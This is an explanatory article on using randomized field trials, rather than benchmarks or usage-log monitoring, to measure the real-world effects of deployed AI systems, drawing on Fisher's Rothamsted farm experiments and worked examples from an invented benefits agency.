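# Randomized field trials for measuring the real-world effects of deployed AI

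## What a field trial of deployed AI measures, and how farm trials became the model

A field trial of deployed AI is an experiment conducted where people use the system, such as a hospital, a call centre or a government office. The experimenters randomly assign some people to get the system (the treatment) and others to carry on without it (the control), then compare the two groups after some weeks or months. Statisticians developed most of this method in the 1920s through experiments on farm plots, which they used to learn which fertilizers and crop varieties raised yields.

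Deployers and regulators want to know what changed because an AI system was introduced. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, treats this as a question about any public programme: whether it had its intended impacts, to what extent, how and why. The question is hard to answer because other things can change at the same time. A department may introduce an AI assistant in March and find in June that its staff decide more claims, but in the same months it may also have hired people, simplified a form or received easier cases.

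### Why a benchmark score does not answer the question

AI systems are usually evaluated with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which graders or a program score the system's output. The score doesn't measure what people do with that output, such as whether they read it, whether they believe it when it is wrong, and how they use the time it saves. Nor does it measure how they would have managed without the system. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call the immediate output a first-order effect and the longer-run consequences of use second-order effects. In their scheme, a buyer can use benchmarks to find out how often a system produces the most accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires programme evaluation, which studies the system in use.

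A randomized study of medical advice illustrates how much a language model's exam scores can differ from its usefulness in practice. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to identify possible conditions in a medical scenario and decide what to do. They randomly assigned participants to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or other sources. Language models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, but the researchers concluded that people were better off searching online or using their own judgement. In 30 conversations that the researchers read, participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Exams can't detect the first problem because their questions already contain the necessary information.

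The three models date from 2024, and a current one might do much better with the public, but its exam score would not establish whether it does. The study was not quite a field trial, because the participants worked from scenarios and were not ill themselves. Exam scores also do not reliably rank systems by their effects. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) calls capability a poor proxy for human impact because models with comparable scores can behave differently and leave their users with different outcomes.

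*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines an AI evaluation randomized controlled trial (RCT) as one that measures the causal effect of AI access or use on a given outcome. A field trial is an RCT run in a real workplace on real work.

### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office would decide 38 claims correctly next week without an AI assistant, and 42 with it. These two numbers are her potential outcomes. Statisticians write them as Y(0) for the control condition and Y(1) for the treatment, and the effect of the assistant on her is Y(1) − Y(0), or four more correct decisions. Nobody can observe both numbers, because next week she will either have the assistant or not.

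Here are four such caseworkers, with invented figures that no real experimenter could have in full:

| Caseworker | Without assistant, Y(0) | With assistant, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 42 | +4 |
| B | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| C | 31 | 37 | +6 |
| D | 46 | 49 | +3 |
| Mean | 40 | 43 | +3 |

The average treatment effect is the mean of the last column, three claims a week. It is an average over a stated population, so it can be positive even when the treatment has a negative effect on some people in that population, as it does on B.

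The office now draws lots to decide which two of the four get the assistant. If A and D get it, the experimenter sees 42 and 49 with the assistant and 45 and 31 without it, and estimates an effect of 7.5. If A and C get it, the estimate is −6. The six possible draws give estimates of 4.5, −6, 7.5, −1.5, 12 and 1.5. Their average is 3, which is the true effect, but the estimate from a single draw can be badly wrong.

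The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone would produce. For the four caseworkers it is about 5.9 claims, the square root of the average squared distance between the six estimates and the true effect of 3. That is nearly twice the effect itself, so a trial this small is useless for measuring it. A real experimenter sees only one of the six draws and has to estimate the standard error from the spread of outcomes within each group. Drawing the groups at random makes that estimate valid.

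All this depends on counting experimental units correctly. An experimental unit is whatever is randomly assigned as a whole. It may be a person, but if an agency assigns software to its offices at random and everyone in an office gets the same software, the unit is the office, however many people work there.

The same person at two different times counts as two units, each with one potential outcome missing. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of a man who takes nothing for a headache and still has it, then takes an aspirin and feels it go away. He doesn't know what would have happened at the later time without the aspirin, and the headache might have gone away by itself. Comparing the same caseworker before and after the assistant arrives has the same problem.

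The notation also depends on two unstated assumptions. Writing a single Y(1) for caseworker A is valid only if her result does not depend on which of her colleagues get the assistant, and if there is only one version of the assistant. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives flu shots as a case where the first assumption fails, since a person is less likely to catch flu if their friends get shots. The second fails for a treatment like "college education", which can mean many colleges and subjects.

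### The soil at Rothamsted

The statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 while writing about crops. He wanted to compare a field's average yield if every plot received one treatment with its average yield if every plot received another. *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences* (2014) calls this "a conceptual experiment", since a plot can receive only one treatment at a time.

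Ronald Fisher approached the problem through practical work. In 1919 Sir John Russell, director of the Rothamsted Experimental Station in England, invited Fisher, then a young mathematician with an interest in genetics, to find out whether the station's old records could yield more information than its staff had extracted. According to Speed's *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"* (1990), Russell soon decided he had hired a genius.

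Fisher's difficulty was that soil varies within a single field. In 1910 two researchers, Mercer and Hall, took an acre of wheat at Rothamsted that looked uniform, treated all of it alike and harvested it in 500 small plots. Even after some smoothing, the yield ranged from about 27 bushels per acre in the poor patches to about 37 in the good ones. This difference, which no treatment had caused, was about 30 per cent of the mean, according to Fisher (1932) in *Principles of Plot Experimentation in Relation to the Statistical Interpretation*.

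The differences that farmers cared about were much smaller. Rothamsted Research's *Methods of Field Experimentation* (1926) put the margin between profit and loss at five or ten per cent, and said that the older kind of trial could be out by at least ten per cent in any one year. Nobody could tell how large the error was in a given trial. Fisher wrote in *The Contributions of Rothamsted to the Development of the Science of Statistics* (1934) that experimenters measured the land and weighed the crop with great care, but their results were not comparably precise.

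Fisher's remedy had three principles. Replication means giving each treatment to several plots, so that chance differences average out and the experimenter can see how large they are. Blocking, which Fisher called local control, means dividing the land into small blocks and putting every treatment in each, so that differences between blocks don't affect the comparison. Randomization means assigning treatments to the plots within each block by chance, which is necessary for a valid estimate of the remaining error.

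Staff at Rothamsted wrote the possible layouts on cards, shuffled them and drew one. The method was expensive, since a single experiment might need 50 to 80 plots, but it let the station print a standard error in its tables of results for the first time.

Fisher set out the principles for a wide audience in a 1925 book, as Piepho (2026) recounts in *Fisher's ideas and the design of field experiments*, and argued for them more fully in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). In a note to the 1926 paper, Fisher remarked that experimenters had somewhat confused the aim of making a trial more precise with the aim of knowing how precise it was. Speed says that when the paper appeared, Fisher could not have named a single experiment that anyone had successfully designed and analysed on these principles. That may be a little harsh, since Rothamsted Research was already reporting two years'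 experience with the new layouts. Within about a decade, researchers were applying the principles to sugar in Australia, rubber in Malaya and tea in India, and psychology and education followed later.

Speed also records the criticism that Fisher's principles deal with differences between plots in one field in one year, which are often far smaller than the differences between years and between places. Even a flawless trial on one farm in one season may therefore not show what would happen elsewhere or in another year. Plant breeders address this with multi-environment trials, in which they repeat the same comparison at many sites over several seasons and analyse the results together.

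### From plots to people

The parts of a farm trial have counterparts in a trial of deployed AI:

| On the farm | With deployed AI | Its role in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | User or office | The experimental unit |
| Soil | Skill or workload | Variation that blurs the comparison |
| Season | Model generation | Conditions that change for everybody at once |
| Crop variety | AI version | The treatment |
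| Yield | Outcome, such as claims correctly decided | What the experimenter measures |

An AI trial is easier than a farm trial in one respect, because whoever runs the software can usually control exactly who gets access and when. *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore advises evaluators to consider an experiment first, and lists three things they could randomize: who gets the system, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training to use it.

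The analogy with farm trials fails in other respects, mostly because people, unlike plots, act on their own. Farm experimenters can discard the border rows of a plot, where one treatment may affect the next, but they would have no similar way to separate two colleagues who share an office and swap prompts. Some people with access to the assistant will ignore it, and some without access will open a chatbot on their own phones. People can also refuse to take part, and they have rights, including in many cases the right to be asked.

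A wheat variety stays the same from sowing to harvest, but a supplier can replace the model behind an assistant in the middle of a trial, perhaps without telling anybody. This breaks the assumption that the treatment is one definite thing. It also makes two rows of the table harder to separate, because a new generation of models can change both the assistant under test and the free tools that the control group uses at home, whereas weather does not alter the seed.

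For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners with experience of randomized trials of AI. The interviewees repeatedly described difficulties with models that change quickly, users whose starting point keeps shifting, large differences in how well people use AI, and real-world settings where the trial groups can't be kept separate.

### An invented benefits agency

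One invented example can show the arithmetic of most designs. A benefits agency has 40 offices with 25 caseworkers each, 1,000 in all, and is considering an AI assistant to help caseworkers decide claims. The outcome is the number of claims a caseworker decides correctly in a week. Without the assistant, it has a mean of 40 and a variance of 100 (a standard deviation of 10).

Of that variance, 5 lies between offices and 95 within them. The standard deviation is about 2.2 claims for the offices' underlying averages and about 9.7 for caseworkers in the same office. Most of the background variation in this agency, the equivalent of soil differences in a farm trial, therefore comes from individual caseworkers.

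Take the simplest trial, in which the agency draws lots among all 1,000 and gives the assistant to 500. If the assistant leaves the variance as it was, the standard error of the difference between the two group means is

√(100/500 + 100/500) ≈ 0.63 claims a week.

With ten caseworkers in each group, the standard error would be √(100/10 + 100/10), or about 4.5. Suppose the assistant really adds two claims a week, which is five per cent of the mean and close to the margin that worried farmers in 1926. That effect is more than three standard errors in the large trial and would probably show, but it is less than half a standard error in the small one, where chance variation would hide it.

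*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for reporting such a result, which includes the population, treatment, comparison, period and uncertainty. If the large trial estimated a gain of exactly two claims in its eighth week, the agency could write that, among its caseworkers, assignment to the assistant raised correctly decided claims by an estimated 2.0 a week in the eighth week of access, compared with usual working, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from 0.8 to 3.2. The agency would need more evidence to draw conclusions about another agency or next year's version of the assistant.

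## What monitoring of deployed AI can and cannot show

The benefits agency could learn a good deal about its assistant without randomly choosing who gets it. It could count how often caseworkers open the assistant, look at what they type, ask them whether it helps, and compare the weekly figures of those who use it with those who don't. Observational monitoring means measuring a deployed system's use and outcomes in this way, without assigning who gets it. It is usually cheaper and quicker than a trial, and many of the published figures on everyday AI use come from it.

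### Logs, incident reports, surveys and records

AI developers hold the largest source of monitoring data, the logs of conversations with their models. People couldn't read them all, and doing so would be intrusive, so developers have a language model read them instead. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes one such system. A model summarizes each conversation, leaving out details that could identify anyone. Software then groups similar summaries into clusters, a model gives each cluster a title, and the system drops clusters that come from too few users. Analysts see topics and counts without needing to open a conversation.

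Anthropic also publishes the Economic Index, a series of reports on what people do with Claude. *Economic primitives*, the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), is based on Claude's answers to set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much Claude decided on its own and whether it succeeded. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) replaced week-long samples with continuous ones that track use by the hour. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

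OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does similar work. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues used automated tools to analyse about 1.5 million chats. The researchers did not read the conversations themselves, according to BGR's *What Do People Use ChatGPT For?* OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on messages from July 2024 to September 2026, and its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work use into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries. OpenAI's *Data Dictionary* gives the sample size as 100,000 messages a month. Signals covers only the kinds of account that individuals generally manage themselves, so if an employer moves its staff to company accounts, their work messages will drop out of the sample even if the way they work hasn't changed.

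OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026) reports that the number of requests business users send to large reasoning models tripled in seven months. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that carries out multi-step tasks for users. Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. In June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens (the word fragments that models write) as in the previous November. The increase could reflect much more legal work or many more drafts of the same contract, and token counts can't show which.

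Incident reports record harms that somebody has noticed, and collections such as the public AI Incident Database gather them. The reports rarely include the number of people using the system, which makes it hard to tell how common a harm is. Ten reports about a chatbot with a thousand users suggest a much higher rate of harm than ten about one with a hundred million. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, also warn that feedback buttons and incident logs can lag behind events and suffer from survivorship bias. This bias arises because people who give up on a tool stop reporting its faults.

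Surveys can collect information that usage logs don't contain. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude users about their work, and it linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage. Most reported gains, 86 per cent in speed and 69 per cent in quality. But the respondents don't represent the workforce. About 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, against 4 per cent of US employees, and only 12 per cent were women. Anthropic also excluded anybody with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the sample includes few people who tried Claude and found it useless. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers fewer people in more depth. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, in which the interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

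Employers' own records have the advantage of containing outcomes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) used them to follow the company's staff over time and found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools.

Outsiders can check little of this. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses often address the labs' own questions. In its pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, but Anthropic still collected the data.

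### The difference that would exist anyway

Suppose the agency gives all 1,000 of its caseworkers access to the assistant, and half of them use it. Eight weeks later, users average 45 correctly decided claims a week and non-users average 37. These figures alone don't show how much of the eight-claim difference the assistant caused.

Let D = 1 for a caseworker who uses the assistant and D = 0 for one who doesn't, and let E[ · | D ] stand for the average within a group. The agency observes Y(1) for users and Y(0) for non-users, so the gap is

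E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0].

Now subtract and add E[Y(0) | D = 1], the average that the users would have reached without the assistant. The gap becomes

{E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]}.

The first bracket is the effect of the assistant on the people who use it. The second is selection bias, the difference between users and non-users that would exist even without the AI. At the agency, the faster and keener caseworkers were the ones who adopted. They would have decided 43 claims without the assistant, the others decide 37, and the assistant adds 2. So

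8 = 2 + 6,

and three quarters of the gap has nothing to do with AI.

Nobody at the agency can observe the 43. The observed figures, 45 and 37, are equally consistent with an assistant that adds eight claims and attracts average staff, one that adds nothing and attracts stronger staff, or one that reduces output and attracts even stronger staff.

More data doesn't correct the estimate. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 6.8 to 9.2, which excludes the true effect of 2. At an agency a hundred times larger, the standard error would be 0.06, and the interval would narrow around the same wrong estimate. A log study of millions of conversations has the same problem if someone uses it to estimate an effect.

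Selection can also hide a benefit. If managers had steered their struggling caseworkers to the assistant, its users would decide 39 claims instead of the 37 they would have decided without it. Other caseworkers would decide 43, so comparing the two groups would make the assistant appear to reduce output by four claims, even though it adds two.

The usual remedy is to compare similar caseworkers, such as those with the same years of experience. If differences in experience account for half of the selection bias, the adjusted gap is 5, down from 8 but still more than twice the true effect. The remaining bias comes from things the agency doesn't record, such as motivation, and the agency can't know how large it is.

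*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Economic Index, examined one week of Claude use in February and found that people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports that the difference persisted after controls for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. Practice may well explain the difference. But people who did badly at first may also have left before reaching six months, and the earliest users may have been more skilled from the start.

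In Anthropic's June survey, the people who most often handed whole tasks to Claude were also the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay and job prospects. The company says it can't rule out that enthusiasm for AI explains both. It used how long each person had been on Claude.ai as a proxy for enthusiasm, and controlling for this barely changed the estimates. How reassuring that is depends on whether time on the site measures enthusiasm, which seems doubtful because early users can be sceptics.

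OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets. But clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

Sometimes the data don't support the claim. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which announced the 2025 study, presented it as showing how ChatGPT creates economic value, partly through increased productivity at work. The study analyzed messages, which are good evidence of what people wanted help with but don't show how they would have managed without ChatGPT.

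### Comparing changes instead of levels

If the agency has figures from before the assistant arrived, it can do better. Suppose they look like this, in claims correctly decided per week:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 42 | 45 | +3 |
| Non-users | 36 | 37 | +1 |
| Gap | 6 | 8 | +2 |

The non-users improved by one claim, perhaps because the agency simplified a form. If the users would also have gained one claim without the assistant, then the assistant caused the other two. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It cancels out any constant gap between the groups, including the part due to motivation, which the agency could never have measured.

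What the method needs in exchange is the parallel-trends assumption: without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. In symbols,

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 1] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | D = 0].

The left side includes the results users would have had without the assistant in the period after it arrived, which nobody observes. Analysts therefore check whether the two groups' results followed similar trends in the months beforehand. This check is sensible, but it can't show that the trends would have stayed similar without the assistant. Suppose the users had also just taken a training course and would have reached 44 without the assistant. Every figure in the table would be the same, but the true effect would be 1.

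The timing of adoption can similarly distort the estimate. If a manager offers the assistant to people after a bad month, most of them would have recovered without it, but the calculation will count their recovery as an effect of the assistant.

Probably the best-known application to AI is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. While an agent chatted with a customer, the assistant suggested replies, which the agent could use, change or ignore. Because agents got access at different times, the researchers could compare how an agent's productivity changed after getting access with how it changed over the same months for agents who did not have it yet. Access raised issues resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average.

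When agents get the assistant at different times, a simple regression will sometimes use those who got it early as the comparison group for those who got it late. If the early group is still improving because of the assistant, the regression subtracts part of the effect it is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used an estimator designed to avoid this.

The study was not a randomized trial, because the company did not draw lots for the order of the rollout. The 15 per cent estimate therefore assumes parallel trends, and would be wrong if, for example, managers had first chosen agents who were about to improve anyway. It is still much better evidence than a comparison of users with non-users. The assistant belonged to the 2020–2021 generation, before ChatGPT, so the figure is no guide to how much a current system would add. A company introducing a tool in stages can avoid the parallel-trends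 assumption by drawing lots for the order.

Wilmers and colleagues did much the same at Anthropic. A Korean summary of their report, Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), describes the design. They compared 192 engineers who adopted AI agents with 74 who did not, and dated adoption from the first month an engineer ran at least five agent sessions. The regression controlled for constant differences between engineers and for anything that affected all of them in a given month. The amount of code adopters added rose sharply, and code written by agents was no more likely than human code to be deleted or reverted later.

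The weak point, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, is that the engineers chose when to adopt the agent. An engineer who starts a big new project has reason to write more code and to try an agent in the same month, so the agent might get credit for output that the project would have brought anyway. The company also tripled in size within a year, and it published only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't test other explanations.

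National statistics allow the same calculation, but with less plausible assumptions. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, sorted US workers into fifths by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. A difference-in-differences calculation would imply that exposure to AI lowered unemployment by 0.08 points. SIEPR does not draw that conclusion, and interprets the figures as a broad softening of the labour market. Interest rates and building booms affect programmers and roofers differently, so there is little reason to expect parallel trends without AI. The comparison could therefore miss an effect of AI in either direction.

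### Observational estimates against experiments

Researchers can test how wrong these observational methods are in practice where someone has already run a randomized experiment. They set aside the randomized control group, build a comparison group from other data, and check whether the methods recover the experimental result.

*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compared the results of a randomized experiment with estimates made without its control group. The National Supported Work programme had given temporary jobs to Americans who had great trouble finding work, and assigned the places by chance. Men given a place earned roughly 900 dollars a year more than men in the control group. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from national surveys. In one of these comparisons, the participants earned about 15,000 dollars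 less than the others, mostly because of who gets into such a programme. Statistical adjustment removed much of the gap, but the adjusted estimates varied widely, and the standard tests of the day did not reliably identify the accurate ones.

Economists have argued about this result ever since. Dehejia and Wahba came close to the experimental answer in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (1999) by matching participants to nonparticipants with a similar estimated chance of taking part. Smith and Todd replied in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005) that this success depended heavily on which participants and variables the analysis included. An analyst without the experiment would not have known which choice was right.

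Observational estimates can be far off even when the data are much more detailed than LaLonde's surveys. In *Close Enough?* (2023), Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomized experiments on Facebook advertisements, using observational data with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They measured lift, the percentage by which an advertisement raises some action. For actions close to a purchase, the median lift was 5 per cent in the experiments and 24 per cent by the better of the two observational methods. For actions early in the process, such as viewing a page, the figures were 29 and 83 per cent.

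*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of 15 campaigns, found errors that differed in size, and sometimes in direction, from one campaign to the next. A single fixed adjustment therefore could not correct them.

Facebook's software picks out people who are likely to respond to an advertisement, so selection is severe. It is unclear whether selection is as strong for AI assistants, but people choose when to consult one, presumably when they expect it to help. For AI, the best-known check against an experiment involved self-reports. In a 2025 trial, experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

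### What monitoring does better than a trial

Logs can reveal uses that nobody expected, which an experiment can easily miss because the experimenter has to decide in advance what to measure. With *Clio*, Tamkin and colleagues found clusters of people who asked Claude to interpret their dreams or to act as dungeon master in a role-playing game. They also found a network of accounts generating spam for search engines. Each of the network's conversations might have looked harmless alone, and the pattern emerged only when the system grouped them.

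Open questions can similarly reveal effects that an agency planning to count only decided claims would not have asked about. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with Claude users in 159 countries. One American freelancer credited Claude with helping to reach a proper diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnosis. A technical support specialist said they were laid off because the company wanted to replace them with an AI system.

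The scale of monitoring matters most for detecting rare events. If a system gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000, a trial with 500 users will almost certainly include no cases, while a service with a hundred million users will produce about a thousand. Monitoring is also fast enough to keep up with models that developers replace every few months.

Some harms can be measured without a control group. Suppose the agency's assistant sometimes invents a regulation and cites it in a letter to a claimant. Without the assistant, the number of regulations invented by AI would be zero for both users and non-users, so the second bracket of the identity is zero and counting the invented regulations gives the effect. This works only for outcomes that can't happen without the system. Claims were wrongly refused long before AI, so counting wrongly refused claims among users would bring back the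 selection problem.

Researchers can also use logs to find questions worth testing in a trial. In the June edition of the Economic Index, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool in which the model works more independently, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. To find out whether fewer prompts lead to worse posts, an experimenter could randomly assign writers to one tool or the other.

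### Field testing without random assignment

Some researchers want to observe use more closely than logs allow, in settings they partly control. Schwartz and colleagues, who argued that benchmarks miss the longer-run consequences of AI, recommend combining red teaming with field testing. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system fail, which reveals what can go wrong. Field testing then shows to what extent those failures occur in regular use.

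Schwartz and Waters have since set out a plan to do this on a large scale. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is building what they call a testing sandbox. Thousands of remote participants are to work through realistic tasks with commercial AI systems, however they like, and note how they phrased requests, where they got confused and when they gave up. The software logs whether they used the AI, how many steps they took and whether they overrode its recommendations. In parallel, scripted chatbot sessions run through the same tasks without people.

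Human scorers and a language model then label both sets of sessions with the same rubrics. If the scripted sessions go well and the human ones go badly, the problem is probably in how people and the system work together. One of the project's examples is a transport company that wants to know which steps in routing and customer notification AI can handle alone and which a dispatcher still has to check. A second part of the project, the metrics hub, is meant to turn the results into regular indicators of, for example, rework or the extra effort some groups need to get the same result.

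Ordinary logs record what people typed, but seldom show that they ignored the answer or spent twenty minutes correcting it. Participants who report on their own sessions can supply that information, and the shared tasks make different systems comparable. Schwartz and Waters compare present AI evaluation to a clinical trial, and their own approach to epidemiology and the surveillance of drugs already on the market. The first comparison is inaccurate because a clinical trial has patients and a control group, and a benchmark has neither. The second fits well, and their approach shares the main limitation of observational epidemiology, which is selection bias.

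FRAME is designed to produce descriptive evidence. The plan doesn't assign anyone to do the tasks without AI, so a participant who seems to save time with the system may have been quick anyway. Participants also work on stand-in tasks and don't serve claimants or passengers of their own, so the sandbox falls short of a field trial. However, the organizers control who gets which task, so they could randomly assign half the participants to do the same work without AI, though this would require a larger panel.

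## Random assignment and a valid estimate of error

Drawing lots removes selection bias, because nothing about an office can affect its chance of getting the AI. Suppose the benefits agency starts with eight of its 40 offices and draws lots to choose the four that get the assistant. There are 70 ways to choose four offices from eight, and each office is in the treatment group in 35 of them. Averaged over the 70 possible draws, the two groups would therefore do equally well without the assistant, even if the offices differ in ways the agency has never measured.

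A single random assignment can still produce groups that differ a great deal. *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments* (Morgan and Rubin, 2012) quotes Fisher's warning that most experimenters will be shocked by how unevenly a random draw distributes their plots. If an experimenter tests two randomly assigned groups for differences on ten unrelated background characteristics, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Randomization can't prevent these differences, but it lets the experimenter calculate how large they tend to be.

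### A randomization test by hand

Suppose the eight offices report these invented results, in claims correctly decided per caseworker per week:

| Group | Results of the four offices | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 45, 43, 42, 38 | 42 |
| Without it | 41, 39, 37, 35 | 38 |

The difference is 4. To find out how easily chance could produce it, start from the hypothesis that the assistant made no difference in any office, which statisticians call the sharp null hypothesis. If it is true, each office would have had the same result in either group. The experimenter can then calculate the difference for all 70 draws, including the 69 that did not happen. Only four draws favour the assistant by 4 or more:

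| Results of the offices drawn | Difference |
|---|---|
| 45, 43, 42, 41 | 5.5 |
| 45, 43, 42, 39 | 4.5 |
| 45, 43, 42, 38 (the actual draw) | 4 |
| 45, 43, 41, 39 | 4 |

Swapping the two groups gives four more draws, with differences of −4 or lower. So 8 of the 70 draws produce a difference at least this large in either direction, and the p-value is 8/70, or 0.11, which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The smallest possible p-value with eight offices is 2/70, or 0.03. With six offices there are only 20 draws and the minimum is 0.1, so the trial could not reach significance however large the assistant's effect was.

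The same reasoning gives a confidence interval. If the assistant adds exactly c claims in every office, subtracting c from the four treated results gives the results those offices would have had without it. With eight offices, the test rejects a value of c only if the four adjusted results are all higher, or all lower, than the four control results. This happens when c is below −3 or above 10, so the data are compatible with any effect from a loss of three claims to a gain of ten.

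An ordinary t-test, which assumes that results follow a bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.09 here. According to Piepho, Fisher saw the randomization test mainly as a check on such simpler methods. The randomization test also works with any measure of the difference between groups. Guo, Lee and Toulis (2025), in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*, measure how much better a machine-learning model predicts outcomes when its inputs include who got the treatment. Their test could detect the effects of an assistant that helps novices as much as it hinders experts, which a comparison of means would miss. It would not show how large those effects were.

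### Why the estimated error is valid

The same eight offices show why random assignment justifies estimating the standard error from the spread of results within each group. Suppose again that the assistant has no effect. The squared distances of the eight results from their overall mean of 40 then add up to 78 in every draw, and the draw only determines how this total divides into two parts:

78 = 2 × (difference between group means)² + (sum of squared distances within groups).

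In the actual draw, the first part is 32 and the second is 46. A draw with a larger difference leaves less variation within the groups, so the real error goes up while the estimated error goes down. Over all 70 draws, the squared difference and the square of the estimated standard error both average 5.57. Speed gives the algebra for any number of plots. This equality depends on every draw being equally likely.

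Now suppose that a manager makes the groups as similar as possible by putting the offices with 45, 43, 37 and 35 in one and the rest in the other. Both groups average 40, so the comparison has no error. But all the variation is now within the groups, so the estimated standard error rises to its maximum of about 2.5, and the trial looks less precise even though the manager has made it more accurate.

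### Gosset's balanced layouts

William Sealy Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published as "Student", argued with Fisher about field layouts until his death in 1937. Gosset preferred systematic layouts, such as two varieties sown in strips in the order ABBA, repeated across the field. If the soil improves steadily from left to right, both varieties get equally good soil on average, so the trend cancels out. *The Experimental Error of Field Trials* (Mercer and Hall, 1911) had already suggested a mirror-image order for the same reason, after finding that yields of mangolds, a root crop, fell slightly from one end of a field to the other. A random draw, by contrast, might put most of the A strips at the better end. Gosset thought "it would be pedantic to continue" with a layout that the experimenter knew was likely to mislead.

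Fisher accepted that a systematic layout could have smaller errors than a random one, but he objected that nobody could tell how large they were. An experimenter might estimate the error from neighbouring pairs of strips or from groups of four, get two different answers, and have no grounds for choosing between them. Overestimating the error does harm too, because the experimenter will then dismiss real improvements as chance.

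Barbacki and Fisher (1936), in *A Test of the Supposed Precision of Systematic Arrangements*, applied Gosset's layout to the yields of a wheat field with only one variety, labelling the strips ABBA as if there were two. "Variety A" came out 1.7 per cent ahead. The estimated standard error was 0.90 per cent using pairs of strips and 0.66 per cent using groups of four, and the smaller estimate would have made the imaginary difference look clearly significant. If they had chosen between ABBA and BAAB at random for each group, the standard error would have been 0.70 per cent.

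This was one layout on one field, and an error of 1.7 per cent could have been bad luck. Speed thinks Gosset was right that, in practice, the gain in precision was worth more than the loss of validity. Gosset was more open to randomizing when the subjects were people, as he showed when he criticized a 1930 milk experiment in Lanarkshire.

### A test on wheat that was all treated alike

A uniformity trial, in which every plot gets the same treatment, allows a much more thorough test. In *An empirical comparison of systematic and randomized field experimental designs*, Piepho, Malik and Williams (2026) used the 500 wheat plots that Mercer and Hall harvested at Rothamsted, which yielded between 2.73 and 5.16 pounds of grain each. They laid imaginary trials over 120 overlapping stretches of 20 plots, assigning each of five treatments, A to E, to four plots. Since there were no real treatments,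 every significant result was a false positive, and a valid test at the 5 per cent level should produce one 5 per cent of the time.

| Layout | False positives | Actual variance of a difference | Estimated variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully randomized | 5.2% | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| Randomized within blocks | 5.0% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Drawn from 993 balanced layouts | 4.5% | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| Systematic: ABCDE EDCBA, twice | 10.0% | 0.095 | 0.079 |
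| Systematic: ABCDE, four times | 1.7% | 0.065 | 0.089 |

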